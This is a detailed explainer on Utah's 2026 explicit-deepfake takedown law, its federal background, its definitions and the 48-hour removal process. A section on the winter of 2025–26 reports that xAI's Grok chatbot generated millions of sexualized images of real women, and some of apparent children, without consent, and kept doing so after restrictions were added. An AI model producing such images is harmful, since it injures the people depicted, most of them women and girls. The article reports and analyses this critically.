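# Utah's 2026 takedown law for explicit deepfake images (House Bill 276)

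## What Utah enacted, and the background to it

House Bill 276 is a Utah law on explicit deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images or videos, usually made with artificial intelligence, that show a real person nude or in a sexual act. From 1 January 2027, it requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove an explicit deepfake within 48 hours of a valid report from the person it shows. It also bars online AI image generators from supplying one without that person's prior consent, and lets the person sue a company that breaks either rule. A separate part of the law covers all digital content, sexual or not, and requires large platforms, AI developers and camera makers to keep or attach data on where a file came from. These duties apply to companies, so someone who makes or posts a fake nude of a classmate does not break this law, though they may well break others.

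Representative Ariel Defay, a Republican from Kaysville, introduced House Bill 276 in January 2026. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Content moderation regulation in Artificial Intelligence Modifications (HB 276)* (2026), gives the day as the 16th, while the Better Utah Institute, which tracks state bills, gives the 20th. The legislature passed the bill on 5 March, when the House accepted the Senate's changes, and the Senate's secretary sent it to the Speaker for signature the same day (Flowers, 2026). Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 24 March, as the Utah Governor's Office announced in *Gov. Cox signs 47 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session* (2026). The law drew press attention in April, and Utah Public Radio covered it on the 29th in *Utah targets explicit deepfake images with new takedown law*. The January draft would have taken effect on 6 May 2026, but the enacted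 law set a later date, which gave companies a little over nine months from the governor's signature to prepare.

### Explicit deepfakes and the people in them

People could fake nude images by hand before AI, but AI reduced the skill and time required. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the history from December 2017, when Reddit users began making fake nudes of female celebrities with face-swapping software. The early programs required technical knowledge and gave uneven results. An "undressing" app from 2019 required less knowledge and had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

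The image generators of the 2020s, which turn a written request or an existing photograph into a realistic picture, removed most of the remaining difficulty. "Nudify" services put such a generator behind a simple website or app. A customer with no technical knowledge supplies an ordinary photograph, perhaps from a school yearbook or a social media page, and has a fake nude within minutes. Ding and colleagues describe a multi-million-dollar trade, and Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, cite investigations that found more than 100 such applications in the Apple and Google app stores. The old advice never to send anyone an intimate picture is no longer enough protection, since the victim need never have taken one.

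These images go by several names. Researchers and lawmakers often use "nonconsensual intimate imagery", which also covers real photographs shared without permission. Journalists often write "deepfake pornography". Ding and colleagues note that activists reject this phrase because "pornography" implies that the person shown agreed to take part. Utah's statute uses "counterfeit intimate image", which it defines using a federal term, "digital forgery".

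Most of the people shown are women and girls. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research and advocacy group, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress on dedicated websites, and 25 of the 26 were women. Children are a large share of the known victims outside public life. Medeiros and colleagues report that since 2023 nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have had cases of students using nudify tools to make sexual images of classmates. They count at least 600 identified victims overall and more than 60 alleged victims in a single North American case. They also report that in 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting line for child sexual abuse material, received over 30,000 reports of users trying to generate such material with AI.

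Those are only the cases that someone noticed, and surveys suggest a far larger number. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) cites a study by the agency, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, that was one child in 25. The total was presumably scaled up from survey answers, so it is much less exact than a count of police or school cases. Even if it were ten times too high, though, it would still far exceed the number of victims whom schools have identified.

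Research on the harm is older than most of the technology. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people about the abuse of intimate images in general, which the legal scholar Clare McGlynn and colleagues published in 2021. Besides immediate distress, the interviews documented ruptured social lives, isolation and a sense of threat to people's very existence. Work specifically on AI fakes, which Ding and colleagues review, has found psychological, physical, financial and reputational damage, and has also found that women withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. Ding and colleagues add a point relevant to any law on the subject, that the crude fakes of the 2010s already did serious harm, so the injury does not depend on viewers believing that the picture is real.

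### Grok, winter 2025–26

The best-documented outbreak came from a mainstream product, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built into the social network X. Users can tag Grok's account in a public post, and it replies in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI added image editing. Users could then alter a real person's photograph with a request of a few words, as AFP reported in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Fontana and colleagues explain that someone who wanted to abuse a stranger with a nudify site had to find the tool, obtain a photograph, generate the fake in private and then find somewhere to post it. On X, a user could do all of this with a single public reply, often using a photograph the victim had posted.

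On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of Grok's image feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, against 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, classed about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, which implies a total of about three million. It also found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample, from which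 the widely quoted figure of 23,000 such images was extrapolated. Bouchaud collected a third sample for the research group AI Forensics between 25 December and 1 January. *Grok Unleashed* reports that 53 percent of the images in that sample showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

These totals include more than explicit deepfakes. The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexual, so its three million must include many that show neither nudity nor a sexual act. Even if only one picture in fifty was explicit, Grok would still have published 60,000 explicit pictures in eleven days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which closed in 2025, held 43,000 videos at its peak.

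X responded on 8 January by letting only paying users create images through Grok's account, and the following week it announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

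The restrictions did not end the practice on X itself either. Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, a period that included the Utah bill's final passage and signing. Of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok produced an image, roughly 3 percent, or 1,500, ended in a sexualized picture of a real person without that person's consent, and the cases continued through the whole period. The 3 percent figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65 percent, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a real person to be sexualized, and their data exclude the private app. About 81 percent of the targets appeared to be women. Content creators and celebrities each made up around a quarter of the targets, and private individuals, who are the least likely to have an agent or a lawyer who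 can get a platform's attention, made up 22.7 percent.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries blocked Grok. The European Commission began a formal inquiry into X, which was still open on 3 December 2026. That day, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called the inquiry a test of whether Europe enforces its existing rules. A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week.

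Defay's bill appeared at the height of the scandal, but there is no good reason to call the scandal its cause. She described the bill as the product of work between Utah's state AI policy office and the industry, as Utah News Dispatch reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026), and said she wanted to protect children and families and restore trust in what people see online. Neither that outlet nor Utah Public Radio mentioned Grok in reporting on the bill. The scandal does show the kind of harm that the law addresses, and it may have eased the bill's passage.

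### Two acts in one bill

The official text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), creates two separate acts with different subjects and different enforcers.

The Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act is the half of the bill about explicit deepfakes. One part contains the consent rule and governs "generation services", which are online services that make intimate images for users on computers the service controls. Another contains the 48-hour removal rule and governs "covered platforms", chiefly services that host what their users post. The person depicted, or that person's heirs, can sue for damages and for a court order to destroy the image. The bill assigns no state agency to enforce the act. It gives companies considerable protection against such suits through a safe harbor, which frees a company from liability if it meets a set of conditions, and a heightened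 pleading standard, which requires a court to dismiss a complaint that lacks specific facts.

The Digital Content Provenance Standards Act concerns provenance data, information attached to a file that records its origin and later changes. Social networks, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users must detect this data and let users inspect it. Developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must embed it in what their systems produce. Makers of cameras and phones have a similar duty for devices they produce from 2028. The Division of Consumer Protection, a state agency, enforces this half of the bill, with fines of up to $2,500 for each violation. Defay told legislators that it answers "our growing inability to distinguish what's real". That aim is reasonable for news footage or a fraudulent advertisement, but it does less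 for someone in an explicit deepfake, who suffers much of the harm even when everyone knows the picture is fake.

### The two federal laws behind it

Utah's removal rule builds on an existing federal one. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, whether real or fake, and requires covered platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Enforcement had begun by October 2026, when KSL reported on it in *Women dominate list of celebrities drawing most deepfake interest*. The Utah act borrows the federal definitions of a digital forgery, an intimate depiction and a covered platform. It requires platforms to run removal procedures that satisfy the federal statute, and provides that nothing in its platform rules expands those requirements. Federal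 law already requires covered platforms to meet the 48-hour deadline, so Utah Public Radio's description of the state as moving ahead of federal regulators is mostly wrong on removal. The change for platforms is that a victim in Utah will be able to sue them without waiting for the FTC to act.

The other federal law is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It generally shields online services from liability for what other people post, so someone defamed in a forum comment can sue the commenter but not, as a rule, the forum. The protection depends on who created the content, so a service that created a picture itself has a much weaker claim to it than one that merely hosts a user's picture. Utah's drafters acknowledged the potential conflict for platforms by stating that the law does not change Section 230 and by forbidding courts to read the platform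 rules as treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of someone else's content. The rules for generation services contain no such clause. Even with the disclaimer, a court will have to decide whether a platform that fails to remove an image is answering for its own inaction or for a user's post, since a user will usually have posted the image.

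## Which images and which companies the law covers

The Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act covers only certain kinds of images and companies, both defined in section 13-72b-101 of the Utah Code. The first draft had broader definitions, but the Utah Legislature then took most of the important terms from federal law, so platforms have few new terms to learn. However, readers have to follow the act's references through three federal statutes to determine whether it covers a given picture.

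### The image

In the Utah act, a "counterfeit intimate image" is the same thing as a "digital forgery" in federal law. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets four conditions for a digital forgery, and the Utah act does not cover a picture that fails any of them. The picture must be an intimate visual depiction, and it must show an identifiable individual. Someone must have made it with software, AI or other technological means, which include altering a real picture. It must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" when "viewed as a whole by a reasonable person".

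The realism requirement probably excludes the most images. The test is objective, so it doesn't help a company to show that a forensic analyst could find traces of AI, or that the victim's friends know she never posed for the picture. Federal law on child sexual abuse imagery has a similar test. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines "indistinguishable" as "virtually indistinguishable" and expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. The Take It Down Act has neither the word "virtually" nor the list of exclusions. The list would add little, since people don't mistake cartoons for photographs, but the missing "virtually" gives a defendant some room to argue that a sixth finger or a blurred join at the neck makes an image distinguishable from a real one.

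It is less clear whether the law covers a realistic nude with "made with AI" stamped across it. No reasonable viewer would take the image for a photograph, and the words "as a whole" may bring the stamp into the comparison. A court could hold that the test concerns only the depicted body. Courts will probably reject the argument that a label defeats the law, because otherwise anyone could evade it with a watermark, but the text does not settle the point. The hidden provenance data that the other half of the bill requires does not raise this problem, because it does not change how a picture looks.

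Utah's act takes its definition of "intimate image" from the Take It Down Act, which takes it from a 2022 federal statute, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. That statute covers pictures of a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or of an uncovered "post-pubescent female nipple". It also covers pictures of sexual fluids on or from a person's body, even if the person is clothed, and of a person engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Congress misplaced the words about sexual conduct, so they grammatically belong to the clause on fluids, and the code's editors marked the passage "So in original". A court will almost certainly treat sexual conduct as a separate category, since the literal reading makes no sense. Sexually explicit conduct includes real or simulated intercourse and masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and "lascivious exhibition" of the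 anus, genitals or pubic area. Utah's act defines the term separately but never uses it.

Utah's act defines an "identifiable individual" as someone "recognizable as an actual human individual" by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, wording that closely follows the federal definition of an identifiable minor. A distinctive birthmark or tattoo can be enough, even if the fake does not show a face. The act does not cover a nude of a person who does not exist, because there is no one whose consent a company could seek.

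Utah's act is less clear about a faceless nude body posted under a real person's name. Under the 2022 statute, "information displayed in connection with" a picture can identify the person, so a caption would be enough. The Take It Down Act and Utah's act both omit those words. Unless a court accepts a name as a "distinguishing characteristic", the person named has no claim under Utah's act.

Utah's criminal code also uses the phrase "counterfeit intimate image", but defines it differently. The definition in the Utah Legislature's *Criminal Offense Amendments* (2024) covers an edited or generated picture that "purports to, or is made to appear to" show a real person's nudity or sexual conduct, even if the picture could not pass for real. It also counts genitals or a breast "with less than an opaque covering", so showing them through a see-through garment is enough. A crude montage can therefore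 meet the criminal definition when a prosecutor charges the person who distributed it, but fall outside House Bill 276's definition when the victim sues the platform that kept it up.

### The companies

The consent rule applies to a "generation service", meaning a person or company that runs an "interactive computer service" on which users can generate intimate images. A service qualifies only if it processes users' requests on computers that the operator controls, "rather than solely on the user's local device", and delivers the finished images through the service. "Interactive computer service" is a term from Section 230 that, according to the Congressional Research Service, covers most online applications and services.

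The law defines "generate" as to create, produce, compose or "materially edit" an intimate image with AI technology, or to facilitate its creation in that way. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) defines AI technology as any computer system, application or product that uses or incorporates AI, and AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. These definitions are broad enough to cover both a nudify site and an online photo editor with a single AI feature.

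"Distribute" covers selling, displaying, publishing or giving access to an image, free or for payment. The legislature added that a generation service distributes an image when it generates one and provides it to the user. This may be the most valuable line in the definitions for victims of nudify tools, because the company breaks the law as soon as it provides the image, even if the user never shows it to anyone. A service that generates an image but uses a filter to catch and withhold it has not distributed it.

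Mainstream image generators are designed to refuse such requests, and it is not obvious that a service designed this way "enables users to generate intimate images". The safe-harbor section suggests that it does, because it offers easier terms to a generation service whose safeguards "categorically prevent" intimate images. Those terms would be pointless if blocking the images took a service outside the definition. The question should seldom decide a case, because a generator distributes nothing unlawful unless its filter fails, and a failure shows that users could generate the images.

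The removal rule applies to a "covered platform" as federal law defines it, which means a website, online service or app that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", such as messages, videos, images, games or audio. A site also qualifies if it publishes or hosts nonconsensual intimate imagery in the regular course of business, so a deepfake site is covered even if its owner chooses every video. Congress excluded broadband providers, e-mail, and services that consist mainly of material the provider selected, where any chat or comments are incidental. The definition therefore normally excludes film-streaming services and newspapers with reader comments.

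It is unclear exactly which companies this definition covers. The FTC's guidance for businesses lists social media, messaging, image or video sharing, and gaming platforms. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns that collaboration tools and hosting services could also count, depending on how the FTC interprets the statute. IAPP notes in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the definition appears to apply to each service separately, so a company can have removal duties for one product even if its main business is something else. The FTC's guidance does not bind Utah courts, which will have to interpret the same federal wording themselves when someone sues.

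Neither definition requires a company to have an office in Utah or sets a minimum size, though the definitions in the provenance half of the bill do set one. May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Utah Public Radio that the bill's language is too vague and that smaller developers will avoid the state. The definition of a covered platform supports her complaint about vagueness. But Congress wrote that definition, and the federal removal duty applies nationwide, so a company cannot escape it by staying out of Utah.

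One company can have both sets of duties. X is a forum for users' posts, while Grok makes pictures on the company's computers and returns them to users. If Grok digitally undressed a woman in a public reply, the consent rule would apply as soon as it supplied the picture, and the removal rule would apply once she reported the post.

The act does not apply to an individual who only orders or posts an image, because its two prohibitions restrict only what "a generation service" may distribute and what "a covered platform" may knowingly allow. A victim can sue only the service or platform that broke its rule. An individual can be a defendant only by running such a service, as the sole owner of a nudify site would. Users may think otherwise, since the act requires generation services to tell them that distributing these images "is prohibited" and that violations may bring civil liability.

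### How the definitions apply to particular images

The table shows how the definitions apply to eight cases. It considers only Utah's act, and other laws cover several of the images that the act leaves out.

| Image | Must a platform remove it after a valid report? | Does the consent rule apply to whoever supplied the tool? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI nude on a social network | Yes | Yes, if an online service made it | "indistinguishable"; "forum for user-generated content" |
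| Crude or cartoon fake | No | No | "indistinguishable" |
| Real person put in a bikini | Usually not | Usually not | "uncovered" |
| Face pasted in by hand | Yes, if realistic | Not for ordinary desktop software | "technological means"; "local device" |
| Image from a model on the user's own computer | Yes, once someone posts it on a platform | No | "solely on the user's local device" |
| Fake sent by e-mail | No | Yes, if an online service made it | "Electronic mail" |
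| Fake sent by private message | Unclear | Yes, if an online service made it | "forum"; "published" |
| Leaked real photograph | No | No | "digital forgery" |

Utah's law leaves out crude fakes, despite the harm they did in the 2010s. Federal law may be wider. Its removal duty covers any "intimate visual depiction", and it defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction that also looks authentic. On a plausible reading, then, an intimate visual depiction need not look authentic, and a platform must remove a crude photomontage under federal law even though the person in it cannot sue under Utah's. A platform could reply that a clumsy montage does not really depict that person's body. This reply is weak, because even a perfect fake shows a body that is not the victim's, and Congress plainly meant to cover perfect fakes.

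Many of the images Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26 showed people in bikinis. Utah's act doesn't cover these pictures, even when the person shown never agreed to them and finds them degrading, because ordinary swimwear covers every body part on the federal list. It is unclear whether the act covers images of people in transparent fabric, because the federal definition uses the word "uncovered" and lacks the criminal code's language about opaque coverings.

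Some clothed pictures may qualify as "lascivious exhibition". The U.S. Code records a 1994 declaration by Congress that exhibition of the genitals or pubic area is "not limited to nude exhibitions", and Utah's chain of definitions ends at that provision. A picture composed to draw attention to the groin might therefore count, but an ordinary beach pose would not. Congress was writing about images of children, so a court might decline to apply the declaration to images of adults.

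A counterfeit intimate image doesn't have to be made with AI. The federal definition covers images made with software, including altered authentic pictures, so a platform must remove a convincing montage made with an ordinary image editor. The maker of a desktop editor has no duty, because the editing happens on the user's device.

An online editor with AI features faces more risk, because the company may be a generation service if users can generate intimate images with the editor. The act would then bar the company from distributing any counterfeit intimate image without consent, whether or not AI made it.

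The largest gap in the consent rule is probably image models that run on a user's own computer. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is not operating a service for others. The developer who released the model and the website that offered the download do not process the user's requests or deliver the picture. The definition still covers an app that does part of the work on its operator's servers, because of the word "solely".

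The law is harder to apply to a nudify site that passes its customers' requests to another company's model. The site may not control the computers that generate the images, and the company that controls them may never deal with the customers. A court could hold that the site processes requests through its own web servers, or that renting computing power is a form of control. Either reading would suit the act's purpose, but a defendant could reasonably argue against both.

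**E-mail and private messages.** The law explicitly excludes e-mail, but only in its definition of a covered platform, so a nudify site that e-mails customers their pictures cannot rely on the exclusion. The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), expects enforcement authorities to treat messaging apps as covered, and the federal definition lists "messages" among the kinds of user content. But a chat between two people is hardly a "forum", and both the federal and the Utah removal procedures concern an image "published on" the platform. Those words fit a channel with thousands of members much more easily than a message to one friend.

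**Leaked photographs.** In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC says the federal removal duty covers images "real or fake", but Utah gives a right to sue only over counterfeit ones. An ordinary phone photograph is probably not a digital forgery, although an extremely literal reading of the definition might include it because phones use software and the result looks authentic. Congress created separate offenses for authentic images and for forgeries, which would be pointless if every digital photograph were a forgery. The definition does expressly include altered versions of authentic pictures.

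The result is hard to justify from a victim's point of view. If a site hosts equally convincing nude pictures of two women, one fake and one real, and ignores both women's reports, only the woman in the fake can sue the site under Utah's act. She may also have to prove that the picture is fake, which could be difficult because it looks real.

### A wrong cross-reference

Utah's definition of a covered platform cites the wrong part of the federal Take It Down Act, a drafting mistake. It cites Section 3, at page 59 of volume 139 of the Statutes at Large (the official collection of federal laws), and a note to section 230 of title 47 of the U.S. Code. Congress defined the term in Section 4, as the FTC (2026) noted in a warning letter to platforms dated 20 May. Section 3, which begins on page 59 of *Public Law 119–12* (U.S. Congress, 2025), contains the removal duty. The U.S. Code's *Notice and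 removal of nonconsensual intimate visual depictions* (2025) gives page 61 for the definitions and prints them in a note to section 223a.

The mistake is unlikely to matter. Section 3 uses the term "covered platform" throughout, and Section 4 defines it for the whole federal act, so a court that starts from Section 3 will still reach the right definition, and there is no competing one. A defendant could argue that Utah has adopted a definition that does not exist, but the Utah Code, in *Statutes*, requires courts to read each provision so as "to effect the objects of the provision". The legislature's lawyers can also correct obvious errors in cross-references under the Utah Code's *Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel established* (2025). Utah's removal rule separately refers to the procedures in Section 3(a), and that reference is correct.

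## How the 48-hour takedown works

Section 13-72b-302 of Utah's law adopts the federal takedown procedure and lists its main parts: a way for the person depicted to report an image, a prominent notice about how to report, removal within 48 hours, and reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The federal statute provides the details, such as what a report must contain.

### One report, hour by hour

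Suppose a student in Logan opens a link from a friend at 7:40 p.m. on Friday, 8 January 2027, a week after the Utah law takes effect. The link leads to a social network she doesn't use, where a stranger has posted a realistic fake nude of her.

Someone who wants an image taken down first has to find the right form. Federal law requires platforms to explain their removal process in plain language, where people will see it. The FTC's guidance suggests letting people file a request directly from the photo or video, and making it easy for people without an account to file one. When the federal duty began, some platforms' reporting options were easier to find than others. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had a menu option that named the Take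 It Down Act. Bluesky's users had to log in, choose "Adult content" and look for deepfakes under that heading. TikTok had an online form, but Indicator could not find a dedicated option inside the app.

A web search may not help her much, because advertisements for paid services can push the platforms' own forms down the results. Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found this in a review that Indicator cites. In October the FTC (2026) sued a paid service that, according to the agency, misled victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks.

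At 8:15 p.m. she submits the form. Under the federal act, her request must be in writing and carry her physical or electronic signature. It must identify the picture and give the platform enough information to find it, so she pastes in the post's address and the stranger's username. It must also include a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, any relevant information she has on that point, and her contact information. Someone she has authorized, such as a parent or a lawyer, could do all this for her. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the act does not require platforms to verify her identity or her account of events, so she does not have to prove either.

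Utah's 48 hours begin only when the platform receives "notice that meets the requirements established in the Take It Down Act", so an unsigned request probably starts neither the state countdown nor the federal one. The same is likely true of a report sent through an ordinary "report nudity" button that collects no signature or contact details.

The platform now has until 8:15 p.m. on Sunday. The statutes set the deadline in hours, with no exception for nights, weekends or holidays, so even a small site needs someone who can act on a Sunday. The federal act also requires removal "as soon as possible" within the 48 hours. The FTC advises platforms to give each request an identifying number and to tell the person whether they removed the picture and, if not, why.

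Say a reviewer takes the post down at 2:30 p.m. on Saturday, a little over 18 hours after the request. The platform must also look for identical copies, which the student does not have to report herself. Its software finds the same file in two other posts, and the platform removes both by Saturday evening. The software misses a fourth post, in which another user has cropped the picture and written the student's name across it. She finds that post on Wednesday and fills in the form again, which starts a new 48-hour deadline.

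If the original post were still up at 8:16 p.m. on Sunday, she could complain to the FTC, as anyone in the country can, and sue the platform under Utah's act. She would have no Utah claim for the time before her request, because section 302 exempts a platform from liability for that period if it follows the procedure in good faith.

### When the platform doubts the report

The meaning of a "valid" federal request is unsettled. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) sets out two readings. Under the first, a request is valid once it contains the required items, whether or not the platform has looked into the facts. Under the second, it is valid only if the picture is nonconsensual intimate imagery, so the platform must reach its own view before the deadline. That could be difficult in two days, because the person pictured may have agreed to the picture and later changed her mind, or agreed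 to one use of it and not another. ZwillGen adds that it can be hard to tell whether a picture is a digital forgery, but this should seldom matter for federal removal, since the duty also covers real photographs.

The first reading fits the text better. Congress listed the contents of a request under the heading "Requirements" and gave no further test of validity. ZwillGen's best evidence for the second reading is the federal immunity clause, which protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith when unlawful publication was "apparent" from the facts or circumstances. A platform would probably have to look at the picture to decide what is apparent. The FTC's advice to explain refusals also implies that platforms may sometimes refuse.

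A cautious platform will usually remove the picture anyway, because wrongly refusing risks a federal penalty. The act has no counter-notice process like the one in copyright law, which lets users ask a platform to restore a post, so a person whose post is wrongly removed has little recourse. Critics of the act fear false reports partly for this reason.

Under section 13-72b-301 of Utah's act, a platform "may not knowingly allow the distribution of a counterfeit intimate image without consent". A platform does so if it receives notice under section 302 and then "fails to comply with the takedown requirements". The student would still have to show in court that the picture met the act's definition of a counterfeit intimate image and that she had not consented. A platform that rejected a complete request would owe her nothing if she turned out to have consented. If it was wrong to reject the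 request, it could be liable, unless the act's safe harbor protects an honest mistake.

Notice under section 302 depends on a reporting mechanism, so a site without one could argue that nobody can give it notice and that it therefore never "knowingly" allows anything. A court could reject that argument by accepting as notice an e-mail that contains all the items on the federal list. It could also hold that notice is only one way to prove knowledge, since the act's pleading rules refer to platforms with "actual knowledge" of an image that the plaintiff had not reported. Federal law does not have this problem, because failing to set up a removal process is itself a violation.

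### Finding the copies

The platform can find the reported post from the form. To find copies among millions of other posts, it needs software that compares hashes, which are short codes computed from files.

An exact hash is a code that identifies a file, like a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used method, computes a 256-bit code from every byte of the file. The same file always gives the same code, and for practical purposes two different files never share one. A platform can compute the code of the reported picture, look for it in an index of everything it hosts, and delete the matches with almost no risk of deleting the wrong picture. However, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so the match fails if someone resizes the picture, takes a screenshot of it or saves it in another format. It can fail even when nobody is trying to evade detection, because apps often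 compress pictures when users upload them.

A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like. One simple version, the difference hash, works as follows:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid nine pixels wide and eight high, and discards the color.
2. It compares each pixel with its neighbor to the right, recording a 1 if the left one is brighter and a 0 if it is not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a code of 64 bits.
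3. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their codes differ.

Resizing a picture barely affects which parts of it are brighter than others, so a resized copy might differ from the original in two or three positions out of 64. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. The platform picks a cut-off, perhaps eight, and treats anything below it as a match. A higher cut-off catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures, so a platform that sets it high needs people to check the matches.

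Perceptual hashes have limits too. Cropping a picture shifts the grid and mirroring it reverses the comparisons, so either can defeat the simple version, though large platforms can use sturdier designs. No hash of this kind identifies the person in the picture. If the stranger uses the same photograph of the student to make a second AI fake with a different pose and background, neither type of hash will match it to the first, so the student will have to find and report it.

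**What counts as identical.** Federal law requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", and Utah's act uses the words "any identical copy". Exact duplicates plainly qualify. A resized version probably should too, because Congress referred to copies of a "depiction", and resizing changes the file but not the depiction. A picture that has been cropped, recolored or captioned is much harder to call identical, so an altered version like the one the student found on Wednesday can lawfully stay online until someone reports it. Orrick advises platforms to consider perceptual hashing because it can detect altered copies, but a platform that removes those without a request is probably doing more than either statute requires.

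The word "known" also gives platforms a weak argument that they only have to remove copies they already know about, which would let them remove less by searching less. But Congress required efforts to "identify" the copies, which would be unnecessary if platforms already knew about them. The FTC's guidance also treats searching as part of the duty and applies the same 48-hour limit to it.

Neither statute clearly requires a platform to keep the picture off after removing it. If the stranger uploads the same file again ten days later, the student may need to send another request. The FTC only advises platforms to "consider" hashing to stop removed pictures from reappearing. Cindy Southworth, Meta's head of women's safety, told Indicator that Meta uses hashing to remove identical copies and to prevent people from sharing new ones.

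**Shared hash lists.** Removing a picture from one network doesn't remove it from others, so the student would have to send each one a separate request. Shared lists reduce that work. StopNCII, run by a British charity, is for adults. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of minors, also named Take It Down. On StopNCII, a person selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which computes the hash and sends only that to the service. StopNCII then passes the hash to participating companies, which check it against what their users post. The picture never leaves her device, so she doesn't have to show it to more strangers.

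The FTC recommends that platforms add hashes of the pictures they remove to a shared list. The network that took down the student's picture on Saturday afternoon could then help another network block it by Sunday, before she knew it was there. But neither federal nor Utah law requires a platform to contribute to a list or check one, and the sites that trade in these pictures have no reason to do so voluntarily. Indicator also notes that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups, through disappearing messages that the people depicted cannot access. Those people have no post to identify in a removal request and may not have a copy of the picture to hash.

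### Federal enforcement since May 2026

The federal removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, exactly a year after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. On 11 May, according to the National Law Review, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent a reminder to 15 of the largest companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit, Discord, and the dating companies Match Group and Bumble. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* contains no accusations, and its advice closely matches the agency's guidance for businesses.

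On the day the duty began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for receiving them. People can complain about a picture of themselves or their child, or on behalf of anyone who has given permission. One complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform, and the FTC tells people not to list duplicates. Utah residents should keep the copy they can download at the end, along with the platform's tracking number, because if they sue over an ignored request, they will have to state when and how they sent it, what it contained and how the platform responded.

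A day later the agency sent sterner letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The FTC (2026) wrote that its staff had reason to believe each site was a covered platform and had failed to comply, including by offering no way to request removal. It said this was not a formal finding, and gave the companies 48 hours to contact it about their plans to comply. The FTC did not publicly name the sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily check whether the letters had any effect.

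A platform that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Neither the removal section of the act nor the FTC's guidance explains how to count violations. If each ignored request is one violation, a platform that ignored 100 requests could owe about $5.3 million, which would ruin a small site but have little effect on Meta. The FTC must also show that the company knew it was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances imply it knew. A company that has received one of the letters will find it hard to claim it didn't know. Congress made it a violation to fail to "reasonably comply", so a single late removal by a platform with a sound system might not lead to a penalty.

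By early December 2026 there was no sign that the FTC had brought a case against a platform under the removal rule, although one may have escaped public notice. The October lawsuit over sextortion help concerned misleading claims to customers. Federal prosecutors have been more visibly active. By June the Justice Department had secured one conviction and announced two arrests, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. ZwillGen also describes a case in which authorities seized the domain names of websites that had allegedly published AI-generated intimate images. But prosecutors brought those cases under the act's criminal ban on publishing the images, so it is hard to predict from them how the FTC will treat a platform that is slow to remove one.

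The FTC's more recent public work on the removal rule has mostly been education. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced a December session for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). Less than seven months have passed without a visible case, so nobody yet knows how strictly the agency will apply the deadline. Investigations take time, so the lack of a visible case does not show that it has lost interest. A complaint may do little for the person who files it because, as the FTC tells consumers, only platforms can remove the pictures.

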